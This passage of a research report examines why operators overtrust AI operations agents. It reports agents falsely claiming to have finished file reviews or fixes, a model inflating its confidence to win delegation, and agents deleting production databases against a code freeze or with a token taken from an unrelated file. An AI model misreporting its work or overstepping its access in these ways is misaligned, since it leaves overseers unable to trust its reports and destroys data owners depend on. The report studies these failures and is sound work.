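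METR began a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025, and the results it reported in February did not show the slowdown again (METR, 2026). Ten developers from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38% less to 9% more. Another 47 developers, who were new to the study, took an estimated 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include no effect.

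The true speedup was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the change. The update doesn't compare the measured times with what the developers believed, so it can't show whether the original 39-point gap has narrowed.

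Programmers still report large gains. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median estimate among 349 technical workers was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much it increased the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. METR examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

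METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey. METR tentatively suggests that its staff lowered their estimates because they knew about the earlier experiment, although they may have overcorrected or do different work. If this explanation is right, evidence about past misjudgements can make people more cautious.

This evidence is only loosely related to overconfidence in operations agents, because a programmer could know exactly how often an agent's code works and still underestimate the time spent instructing it and checking the results. The evidence is also limited, though well known. METR knows of only one study, the experiment with 16 developers, that compared perceived and measured gains for the same people on the same measure.

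On-call engineers have one advantage over programmers, because monitoring tools record when a service failed and recovered. But those records don't show how long recovery would have taken without the agent.

### How expectations move between tasks

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, collected people's forecasts of an AI system's performance on everyday tasks. Forecasts of this kind are missing from operations. The 240 participants worked through ten items in each of three tasks: checking grammar, planning trips and answering questions about pictures. For each item, they either answered themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the right answer and estimated the chance that the AI would get the next item right. The researchers had scripted the AI's answers so that 30% were right on grammar, 60% on trips and 90% on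 pictures.

Participants carried their expectations from one task to the next, although the tasks had little in common. When they ended a task with a belief 10 points higher, they started the next one about 3 points higher.

They also learned slowly. The researchers compared each change in belief with the one that Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, would produce:

**Change in belief = (outcome − current belief) / (n + t)**

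The outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and *t* is the number of results seen so far. *n* measures how firmly someone holds their starting belief, as a number of earlier results. The researchers worked out *n* by asking people how one right or wrong answer would change their belief. Someone who starts at 80% with *n* = 10 and sees a failure should lower their estimate by 0.8/11, or 7.3 points. Participants' beliefs moved about 52% as far as the formula required, which here would be 3.8 points.

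People let the AI answer more often when they thought it was accurate, and less often when they were confident in their own ability.

If on-call engineers think the same way, a series of good diagnoses would make them expect more from an agent's repairs, and a few failed repairs wouldn't lower that expectation enough. The engineers who used ARGUS seem to have avoided this mistake, perhaps because they knew the work well. People in the experiment got the right answer immediately after every item, but in operations a bad repair may go unnoticed until the next restart, so engineers could well learn more slowly.

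Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) found in *Assistant or Actor?* that people set different limits for different tasks. Twenty computer science students did five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can run commands, edit files and send messages. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

| Job | Trust | Wish to approve |
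|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a schedule | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The agent sent the email without showing it first, and all 20 students called this the riskiest part of the job. One admitted telling the agent to send it but still thought it should have stopped for a review. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", which is regret over what an agent did without asking, even if it did it well.

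Checking the assignment had the highest stakes, but the students could verify the answer before submitting anything. The researchers therefore suspect that trust fell because the email could not be undone and went to someone else. That is plausible, but the students also rated the email as the least successful of the five jobs, so its quality may explain part of the drop.

The two studies are compatible because Biswas and colleagues measured how accurate people expected the AI to be, whereas Pochampally and colleagues measured trust and the wish for control. A person may apply the same general impression of an agent's ability to different tasks and still want to approve any action they can't undo. So an engineer who insists on approving every database change may still overestimate the agent's database skills.

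### What surveys of operations staff can tell us

Surveys cover many more people, but they mostly measure what people want, allow or hope for. None of the surveys below measured how often people expect the agents to succeed, and several come from companies that sell operations tools.

Two surveys from organisations that don't sell such tools suggest that enthusiasm is falling. In Uptime Institute's *Preventing skill decay as AI use expands* (2026), 40% of data centre operators named reduced human error as a potential benefit of AI, down from 51% in 2025. Their work differs from that of engineers who repair software.

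The other survey, from the technology publication VentureBeat, asked whether organisations let agents change production systems after automated checks, with no human review. *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* (Plumb, 2026) reports that, among organisations that use autonomous agents, the share that allowed this or planned to within a year fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. A different group of volunteers answered each month, so the true drop may be much smaller. Of the organisations that test agents before release, 61% said that an agent or another AI feature had passed the tests and then caused a failure that customers noticed.

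Two vendor surveys seem to contradict each other. Cisco (2026), which sells network equipment, surveyed 1,396 people and found that 80% accepted high or full autonomy for AI on production networks. In a survey by Riverbed, which sells monitoring software, 77% of respondents said their organisation didn't want AI to make operational decisions without human approval, according to *Enterprises aren't quite sold on autonomous IT operations* (Kobie, 2026).

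Most of the conflict comes from differences in what each company counted. Cisco's 80% combines high autonomy with full autonomy, and only 24% of its respondents supported full autonomy with no human oversight. That is close to the 23% in Riverbed's survey who didn't say their organisation insisted on approval. The questions differed, but most people in both surveys seem to want agents to do a lot of work under human control.

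Practitioners also express a good deal of caution in interviews and reports. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) interviewed 25 security operations staff, who watch for attacks. Most valued language models for reports and summaries, but a majority rejected them for detecting attacks and analysing incidents. In the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?* (2026), Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, praises Claude's ability to search logs but warns that it still confuses correlation with cause. This caution runs against the commercial interest of Anthropic, which makes Claude.

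None of this shows whether expectations are too high. An organisation may have good reason to let an agent restart test servers without review, and one that reviews every action may still expect nearly all of them to be right. Many organisations probably don't know how well their agents perform. *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an industry survey in which 62% of IT professionals used agents to diagnose outages, and 56% couldn't measure the quality of their agents' output.

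### Who might be overconfident, and about what

Managers seem more optimistic than the people who do the work. In a survey of 418 practitioners for the 2026 site reliability report by Catchpoint, a monitoring vendor, 60% of directors said AI had reduced toil (repetitive manual work), compared with 38% of engineers without management duties. Riverbed (2025), another vendor, found in its own survey that leaders were more optimistic about the returns from AI operations tools than people closer to the technical work. VentureBeat found a similar pattern. In July, 88% of those with the final say over AI purchases allowed or planned unreviewed changes, compared with 75% of all respondents whose organisations used agents. In August, the figures were 61% and 56%.

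Both groups' answers could be accurate. Catchpoint suggests that each group sees a different part of the work. Directors benefit from clearer incident reports, while somebody else has to check the AI's suggestions and maintain the tools. No survey compared either group's answers with an agent's actual results. But managers often decide which permissions an agent gets and how many people stay on call, so any overconfidence on their part could do more harm than one engineer's.

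There is less evidence about newcomers. Engineers who used ARGUS said it saved 20 to 30 minutes on unfamiliar messaging faults but only two to five on routine Kubernetes ones. An engineer who had joined the company three months earlier found it especially helpful on a system they didn't know. People may therefore rely on an agent most when they are least able to check its work. But this engineer had 15 years of experience, so we can't conclude much about beginners from this case. In METR's survey, people with more experience of AI tools reported larger gains, so inexperience with AI may not be the main problem. A search found no evidence on small teams.

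People may also misjudge an agent's limits more than its skill. The ARGUS report on the missing program was correct in what it covered, but it didn't mention that ARGUS couldn't see AWS. The students mostly thought OpenClaw did its jobs well, but they were upset that it acted without asking. Before the sessions, 15 of the 20 had listed security and unintended actions among their concerns. Even so, eight students were surprised when the agent saved a schedule as a file without being asked.

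This explanation fits the evidence better than general overconfidence does, but it is based on two small studies, neither of which asked people to predict what the agent would do. Production incidents provide more examples, though they show what people allowed an agent to do more clearly than what they believed about it.

### Can people expect too little?

Some engineers start out too wary. When a company introduced Log-Insight, a system that summarises the likely cause of an outage, engineers at first hesitated to act on its summaries, according to *Log-Insight* (2026). Each summary lists the figures behind it, which engineers can check against the original logs in under 30 seconds. They said being able to check was the main reason they became willing to use the system.

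*Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people tended to overestimate AI agents compared with themselves, but those who saw a system's weaknesses early on then underestimated it.

When agents improve quickly, people who learn slowly can underestimate them. Suppose a team believes that Claude Opus 5 makes lasting repairs 36% of the time, its pass rate in Fu and colleagues' test, and gives that belief the weight of 20 incidents. The team then switches to Opus 5.5, which passed 54% of the time. After ten incidents at the new rate, Bayes' rule would put the team's estimate at (0.36 × 20 + 0.54 × 10) / 30 = 42%. If the team updated half as much, like the participants in Biswas and colleagues' experiment, its estimate would be only 39%, 15 points too low.

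But a team that expects every new model to bring a similar gain can overestimate the next one. GPT-6 Sol scored only two points higher than its predecessor in the same test, so a team that expected another 18-point gain would have overestimated its score by 16 points.

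## Why can an agent seem more dependable than it is?

Engineers judge an agent mostly by its own reports and by the incidents they have watched it handle, and both can make it look better than it is. Researchers have measured how agents misjudge and misreport their work, mainly on programming tasks. There is less evidence about how people respond, and the experiments described here did not involve operations work.

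### Agents expect to succeed too often

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested whether agents can predict their own success. A coding agent attempted 100 difficult programming tasks, and a second agent running on the same model estimated the chance that each attempt would succeed. Some estimates were made before the work, when the second agent could read the existing code but not run it. Others were made at three points during the work, and after it, when the second agent could see the finished change. In another version, the researchers told the second agent to look for bugs in the finished change before giving an estimate.

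| Model | Actual success | Estimate before | Estimate after | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

The estimates were also a poor guide to which attempts had failed. If we pick one successful and one failed attempt at random, guessing will identify the successful one 50% of the time. Using the estimates made after the work identified it 51% to 58% of the time, depending on the model. Using those made before the work was slightly better, at 53% to 64%, though the difference may be chance.

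Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible solution distracts the second agent from how hard the task is. On one task, the agent first estimated a 45% chance of success because the change depended on an exact setting name that it couldn't look up. After it saw code that looked reasonable, its estimate was 82%, but the code failed. Estimates usually fell during the work, but they fell about as much on successful attempts as on failed ones, so a drop in confidence wasn't a useful warning.

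Telling the models to look for bugs brought all three models' estimates closer to the truth. For a one-line fix that failed, an ordinary review estimated an 85% chance of success, while the bug-hunting review estimated 25% after finding that another part of the program would still leave out the new data. But with GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered estimates by about the same amount on good work (11 points) as on bad work (12 points), so an engineer could get the same benefit by subtracting a fixed amount from every estimate. With Gemini and Claude, estimates fell further on bad work than on good work, which is more useful, but that difference could be due to chance.

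Asking several models to predict the outcome doesn't solve the problem either. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, also found overconfidence in every model they tested, although most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they could do. In one experiment, they offered each model nine programming contracts in turn, with a $1 reward for success and a $1 penalty for failure. They chose the contracts so that each model could complete about half of them. Even after several failures, every model still predicted that it would succeed more than half the time. Claude Sonnet models learned to turn down more contracts and earned more as a result, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed.

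The models' decisions to accept or decline were roughly rational given their estimates, so their poor decisions came mainly from estimates that were too high. If operations agents work the same way, an agent that overestimates a repair's chance of success will sometimes go ahead when it should have asked for help.

In another of Barkan and colleagues' experiments, Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, but the estimates in Kaddour and colleagues' study fell. One possible reason is that Barkan and colleagues got their estimates from the working model after every tool call, while Kaddour and colleagues got theirs from a separate agent that read the record.

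Some newer models are overconfident too. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested how well models forecast their own success on tasks that agents complete by typing commands, such as configuring systems and managing services. These tasks are closer to operations work than most programming tests are. GLM-5.2, a large model, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one benchmark and 15 on another, and two small models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

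Some models are more overconfident than others, so an engineer can't correct every agent's estimates by the same amount. A correction that suits one model may also be wrong for its successor. In one of Barkan and colleagues' experiments, the more capable Claude models were less overconfident.

### Unfinished work reported as finished

An agent's final message can overstate what it has finished, even when nobody asks it for a confidence percentage. In a test by Fu and colleagues, agents reported most of their partial repairs as complete. Agents reviewing files behaved similarly in a larger test.

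Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models five sets of files to review, including a configuration for Terraform, a tool that sets up servers and networks from text files. Each set was small enough for the models to take in at once. The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent saw even one line that appeared nowhere else. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs.

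The agent's report was misleading in 80.4% of those incomplete runs. About two thirds of the misleading reports claimed a full review, and the rest didn't mention that anything had been skipped. The share of incomplete runs with misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, and more capable models in the same family weren't reliably more honest about what they had skipped.

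The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed to have reviewed every file missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. An engineer who reads "I checked all the configuration files" may therefore stop looking while many defects remain.

These rates don't apply to every task. Smyth and colleagues made the reviews long and demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. The reviews are fairly similar to searching hundreds of configuration files for the cause of an outage, but quite different from a quick check of one failed service.

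Agents also claim success after changes that didn't work. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined older models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on simulated customer-service tasks. The agents claimed success in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks, but only 3% of failed telecom tasks. The telecom rate may be lower because a simulated customer could check whether the fix had worked, although the tasks also differed in other ways.

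False reports of success can make an agent's track record look better than it is. Suppose an agent resolves 80 of 100 incidents but reports half of its 20 failures as successes. A manager who counts its closing messages will see a success rate of 90%.

The length of a run can also mislead. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to work for a set time, and GPT-6 Astra kept to it closely. But in 14 of the 158 runs they reviewed, it seemed to finish early and then wait for the time to pass. An agent that spends an hour on an investigation may therefore have worked for much less than an hour.

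### What an agent can gain by sounding sure

An agent might also exaggerate because it gains from doing so. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) study this possibility with a simple model in *The Confidence Game*. A user can do a task herself, which always works, or delegate it to an agent, which may fail. A completed task is worth 1.00 to her. Doing it herself takes 0.50 worth of effort, and delegating it costs 0.10 in fees.

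The agent knows whether it has an 85% chance of success (an easy task) or a 15% chance (a hard one). It reports one of those numbers to the user and collects the fee whenever she delegates, even if it then fails. If it reported honestly, she would delegate only the easy tasks. Delegating an easy task is worth 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75 to her on average, more than the 0.50 she gets from doing it herself. Delegating a hard one is worth only 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05.

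Suppose there are 100 tasks, of which 80 are easy:

| | User's expected gain | Agent's fees |
|---|---|---|
| The user does everything herself | 100 × 0.50 = 50 | 0 |
| The agent reports honestly | 80 × 0.75 + 20 × 0.50 = 70 | 8 |
| The agent always reports 85% | 80 × 0.75 + 20 × 0.05 = 61 | 10 |

By always sounding sure, the agent earns 25% more, and the user loses almost half of the 20 points she would have gained with an honest agent. Realising that the agent exaggerates doesn't help her here, because she can't tell which tasks are hard, and delegating everything still beats doing everything herself. If only 50 of the tasks were easy, believing the agent would leave her with 40 points, fewer than she would have with no agent.

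The agent's reputation may not be enough to keep it honest. Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting isn't an equilibrium in a two-round version of the game. If the user believes that all reports are honest, she will put a failure down to bad luck, since even easy tasks fail 15% of the time. The agent can then exaggerate without losing her trust.

The researchers also had a language model, gpt-oss-120b, play the agent. When they told it a task was hard, it still reported 85% confidence in 56% of cases. On real mathematics questions, where it had to judge its own chances, playing the game doubled its overconfidence from 9.6 to 19.2 percentage points.

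The game only loosely resembles the conditions in which deployed agents work. The prompt described the model as "strategic" and instructed it to maximise its payoff, and the user was a formula rather than a person. Operations agents don't normally get such instructions, and an on-call engineer can't be certain of fixing an outage alone. The experiment shows that a model can distort its stated confidence when it has a reason to, but not whether the agents that AWS and Microsoft sell do this.

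Training could create a similar pressure without anyone intending it. If graders reward work that looks finished, a confident claim of success may score better than an honest account of what is missing. Smyth and colleagues suggest this as an explanation for their results but didn't test it. They cite OpenAI, which blamed false claims by its earlier o3 model on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI reported reducing the problem by rewarding o3 for admitting failure on impossible tasks. But in Smyth and colleagues' test, OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

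### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

Agents usually explain their diagnoses, and a good explanation can make a wrong diagnosis more convincing. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed 301 people a language model's answers with explanations of different styles. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling which were right, according to Koch's review, *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026).

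Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found that AI help mainly benefited people when the AI was right. They took the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI had answered correctly and by 5.3 points on those it had answered wrongly, though the smaller rise could be due to chance. People also tended to favor the first suggestion, even when the second was right.

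The result gives little reason to expect that someone will notice an agent's mistake just because the agent has explained its reasoning. However, the participants were members of the public rather than experts. They also saw the suggested answers and the explanations together, so we can't tell how much the explanations contributed. The result also doesn't show that AI help made people worse at answering the questions the AI got wrong.

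The payment incident shows how this could happen in operations. The faulty cache filled the service's memory and slowed down payments, and traffic then rose because the checkout page resent its requests. Suppose the agent writes instead that a surge in traffic filled the memory and slowed down payments. An engineer who checks the dashboards will find that traffic rose, memory filled up and payments slowed down, even though the agent has the order wrong. A longer report with more graphs could make the agent's account more convincing without making it more accurate. It would be more useful to know whether memory use started to climb before traffic did, because the two explanations differ on that.

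Explanations can also help. Koch cites research in which people made better decisions about what to delegate when explanations made clear how human and AI reasoning differ. An agent could apply this by stating in its report which evidence would count against its diagnosis.

An AI reviewer may not be a good substitute for a careful engineer, because confident wording can sway it too. When Advani had language models judge whether agents had completed their tasks, the models gave higher completion scores to runs with phrases such as "successfully updated", whether or not the task had succeeded.

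### From one good demonstration to daily use

People also generalise from what they have seen an agent do. An engineer who sees an agent diagnose problems well could come to expect that it will repair them well too, though this is only an inference from Biswas and colleagues' results.

A demonstration can create false expectations because it may show only one successful run, chosen in rehearsal, while an on-call engineer has to work with whatever the agent finds during the incident. Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, had agents diagnose the same test incidents several times. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, found the right cause at least once in 89% of incidents, in most runs in 74%, and in every run in only 51%.

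A recorded demo can make even a very unreliable agent look dependable, because the presenter can run it several times and show only a success. If an agent diagnoses an incident correctly half the time, the chance of at least one success in five independent attempts is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%.

The results varied partly because the agents' conclusions depended on the order in which they found the evidence. When Jha and colleagues guided the agents from the symptoms to the cause, without giving them new information, the models' scores for being right in most runs improved by 14% to 70%. A demonstration on a small, tidy system may have a similar effect, because the agent has fewer chances to start in the wrong place. However, Jha and colleagues didn't measure how much a demonstration changes what people expect.

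### Ninety-five easy incidents and five severe ones

Suppose an agent handles 100 incidents in a year. Ninety-five are easy incidents, such as a program that needs a restart, and five are severe outages. The agent resolves 93 of the easy incidents and one of the severe outages, so its success rate is 94%.

The 94% success rate is accurate, but it depends little on how the agent handles severe outages. If the agent had resolved none of the five severe outages, its success rate would have been 93%, and if it had resolved all of them, 98%. An engineer who expects the agent to handle the next severe outage because of its 94% success rate is relying almost entirely on evidence from easy incidents.

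If each failure on an easy incident adds ten minutes of extra work and each failure on a severe one adds ten hours, the two easy failures add 20 minutes in total and the four severe ones add 40 hours. More than 99% of the extra work comes from the severe incidents, which barely affect the success rate.

The numbers are made up, and severe outages aren't always difficult to fix. A bad release can take down a company's whole service, and an agent may be able to fix it by rolling it back. But severe outages can also involve unfamiliar faults, on which Clark and colleagues' agents did much worse. None of the experiments described here tested whether engineers who come to trust an agent on easy incidents then trust it on severe ones, so the claim that they do is also an inference.

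An agent may seem dependable because its trial period included no severe incidents. If 5% of incidents are severe, a trial of 20 incidents has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of including none. The team could then give the agent more access without having seen it respond to a severe incident.

Reporting severe outages separately would help, but there are too few in a year to judge the agent by. If it resolves one out of five, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 1% to 72%. Even if it resolves all five, the interval starts at 48%. To be 95% confident that the agent fails in fewer than one severe outage in ten, the team would need to see it resolve 29 in a row. At five a year, that would take nearly six years, and the team would probably have changed models several times by then.

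## What went wrong when agents were trusted with production systems?

Between July 2025 and April 2026, coding agents deleted the production databases of three small organisations, whose founders described the incidents in detail. None of the agents was responding to an outage, but each had access to a live system.

All three founders eventually got their data back. It is harder to establish what they believed about their agents before the deletion, because almost everything they said about this came afterward.

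### Replit and SaaStr, July 2025

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people in the software business. In July 2025 he was building an app for it on Replit, a platform where an agent writes and runs code from plain-language requests. On July 16 he called Replit "the most addictive app I've ever used" in a post quoted in Futurism's *Oops, AI Did It Again*.

About a day later, the agent deleted the app's database, which held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles, according to SaaStr. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which bars all changes to the software, and had repeated his instructions to the agent eleven times in capital letters.

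At the time, Replit used one database for both testing and production, so an agent that was building the app could also change its live data without having to find a password. 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* quotes a message in which the agent reported running "npm run db:push". A command with that name usually changes a database's tables to match the program's code, which can erase data.

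The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that he couldn't roll it back. But The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that covers database changes, and Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data manually. None of these accounts gives the recovery time. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* put the loss at around 100 hours of work, on a demonstration app that contained real data.

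| Subject | What Lemkin seems to have believed | Evidence for the belief | What was true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | It was worth using even though it ignored freezes | His posts from that week | It could also erase live data |
| Credentials | Different environments had different databases | He said so afterwards | They shared one |
| Backups | The data was gone | He believed the agent at the time and said so later | He could restore it |
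| Confirmation | Repeated orders would hold the agent back | Inferred from the eleven warnings | Nothing on the platform enforced a freeze |

The belief about confirmation is the least certain. In a post of July 18, reproduced in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*, Lemkin recalled being excited to return to Replit the previous morning "despite it constantly ignoring code freezes". He had already seen the agent disobey him. He seems to have underestimated how much damage its disobedience could do, more than how likely it was to disobey.

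Lemkin's trust in the agent's account of the backups is more surprising, because the agent had just deleted his database. He later told Fortune that the same things would have happened even if he had known better, but that he would have challenged what the agent told him about the loss. If he had kept believing the agent, he might have given up on data that he could restore.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable", and the company began separating development and production databases within days. According to Replit's documentation, its agent now reads production data through a read-only copy for most apps.

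### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

On February 26, 2026, an agent deleted the website for DataTalks.Club's free courses in data engineering and machine learning. The site held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard scores. Alexey Grigorev, the founder of DataTalks.Club, described the deletion in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, which he published in March as alexeyondata.

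Grigorev was moving a different website to AWS, using Claude Code to run the infrastructure tool Terraform. Claude advised him to keep the new site's setup separate from the course site's. He overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, so the agent was working in a project that also controlled a live system.

Terraform keeps a state file, which lists everything it manages. The loss came from what was on that list at each step:

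1. Grigorev had a new laptop, and the state file was still on the old one. With an empty list, Terraform treated everything as missing and started building it all again.
2. He stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile he copied over the old Terraform folder. The agent unpacked it, which put the live course site on the list.
3. The agent proposed running "terraform destroy", which deletes everything on the list, because this would be "cleaner and simpler" than removing items individually. Grigorev let it go ahead.

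At about 11 p.m. the command deleted the database, the network and the rest of the site's infrastructure. It also deleted the nightly backups, because the request to AWS included them. To get help quickly, Grigorev bought a support plan that added about 10% to his AWS bill. AWS's support staff found a copy of the database that he couldn't see in his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone had 1,943,200 rows.

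| Subject | What Grigorev seems to have believed | Evidence for the belief | What was true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | It was removing only duplicates | He said so in his March post | It was removing the live site |
| Credentials and access | Terraform's list was in shared storage, and then that it held only duplicates | He said so in March and in a later interview | The list was on his old laptop, and the agent later loaded the production version |
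| Backups | The nightly copy would survive | He said so in both accounts | It disappeared with the database, and only AWS could recover it |
| Confirmation | The agent would show him a list before deleting anything | He recalled this in the interview | The agent could run commands without his approval |

Nobody recorded any of these beliefs before the deletion. The later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, differs from the March post in small ways. In the interview, Grigorev recalls telling the agent not to touch production, which the post doesn't mention. The agent argues for "terraform destroy" in the post because it is simpler, and in the interview because deleting things one by one is boring. The main sequence of events is the same in both, but the exact words are less reliable.

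Grigorev told Rootly that he had been running Claude Code in a mode that skips approval prompts. But a prompt might not have saved the database, because he had seen the proposal to destroy everything on the list and thought it made sense.

Grigorev doesn't blame Claude. In March he wrote that he had relied too much on the agent and on backups he hadn't tested. In the interview he added that his remaining problem was "overconfidence in my Terraform skills". His familiarity with Terraform seems to have led him to delegate more, although a confident expert might be expected to delegate less. He teaches Terraform and thought he knew what the command would delete, so he didn't check the list.

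### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for bookings, payments and tracking vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* how the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database.

The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. It looked for an API token, a key that lets a program send commands to a service, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it worked for every operation on the account. The agent deleted the production volume and its backups with a single request, in nine seconds.

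Crane restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping customers reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

The deletion happened on Friday, April 24. Crane's post, published on Saturday, April 25, said it happened "yesterday afternoon". Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* also gives April 24, but The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds* gives April 25. April 27 appears on OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry generated automatically from news coverage.

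The same entry mistook Crane's "30 hours" for the length of the outage. It was the time between the deletion and his post, when he still had no answer about recovery. Railway recovered the data on Sunday, about two days after the deletion, according to *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) shows Crane's post announcing the recovery with the date April 27, possibly because of a time difference. Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said the restoration took 30 minutes, but they were counting from when Cooper got involved.

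Railway and Crane agree about the command but not about the token or the backups. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited at all. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab wrote that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, though the process didn't make the choice obvious. A token restricted to staging would have stopped this deletion, but Railway didn't offer a token that could only manage domains. If the domains belonged to production, a token limited to production might still have let the agent delete the volume.

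Crane also believed the newest backups were gone. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion made them look unavailable to the customer, and that Railway separately keeps off-site copies for disasters. Those copies were fortunate for PocketOS, but Crane couldn't have planned around them, since for more than a day Railway itself couldn't promise him a recovery.

| Subject | What Crane seems to have believed | Evidence for the belief | What was true |
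|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | A leading model with written safety rules was a sound choice | He said so the day after | It deleted storage that nobody had asked it to touch |
| Credentials | The token was only for web domains | He said so the day after | It gave access to the whole account |
| Backups | They would survive the loss of the volume | Inferred from his complaint | They disappeared from his view, but Railway could recover the data |
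| Confirmation | Something would interrupt the deletion of production data | Inferred from his complaint | The request took effect immediately |

On the Tuesday after the deletion, Crane told ABC News, "I thought we were protected". This is the clearest statement of misplaced confidence in the three cases, and it applies to the whole setup, including the agent and the vendors' safeguards.

Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions for 48 hours so customers could reverse them, but the older route the agent used did not. By May 1 Railway had added the same delay to that route, according to its *Changelog #0288* (2026). It also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to make the scope of tokens clearer.

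The delay would have saved Crane's data, since he contacted Railway within ten minutes. But a company that closed for the weekend might not discover a Friday-afternoon deletion until Monday, after the 48 hours had passed. Abdelwahab nevertheless writes that "this issue can't happen moving forward". He also claims that agents can't "go rogue" through Railway's newer connection for AI tools, because it offers only predefined tools. These limit what an agent can do, but an agent can still choose the wrong one.

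In *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, an undated thread on Railway's forum, a customer called dimau asked for a token that could read production but not change it. The accepted answer was that Railway had none. The person who answered also suggested written instructions requiring the agent to ask before doing anything destructive, and PocketOS had relied on written instructions too.

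### Agent error or permission error?

The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that an AWS service interruption had involved Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Amazon responded by blaming access settings. The dispute affects what to fix as well as whom to blame. Amazon's explanation suggests correcting the permissions, while an agent error would also raise doubts about Kiro.

Accounts of the three deletions also differ on what was to blame. Grigorev blamed himself, and Fortune (2026) attributed his loss to "a small setup mistake on a new laptop". Crane blamed Cursor, Railway and the design of the backups. Cooper spoke of a "rogue customer AI" but also mentioned the token's full permissions. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469*, a software-generated classification lists "AI" as the main cause, although the entry's description mentions the token's broad permissions.

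The companies' explanations also tend to suit their businesses, which doesn't make them false but does mean they don't come from neutral parties. Railway sells hosting, and its chief executive named the customer's AI first when explaining what went wrong. Amazon, which makes Kiro, pointed to the settings around the tool.

The argument for calling these events permission errors is strong. Any person, script or intruder with PocketOS's token could have deleted the volume. Grigorev had let an agent working on an unrelated task reach a live site. Lemkin's freeze was a written instruction that no technical control enforced. In each case, blocking the agent's access to production would have prevented the loss, even if the agent had made the same decisions.

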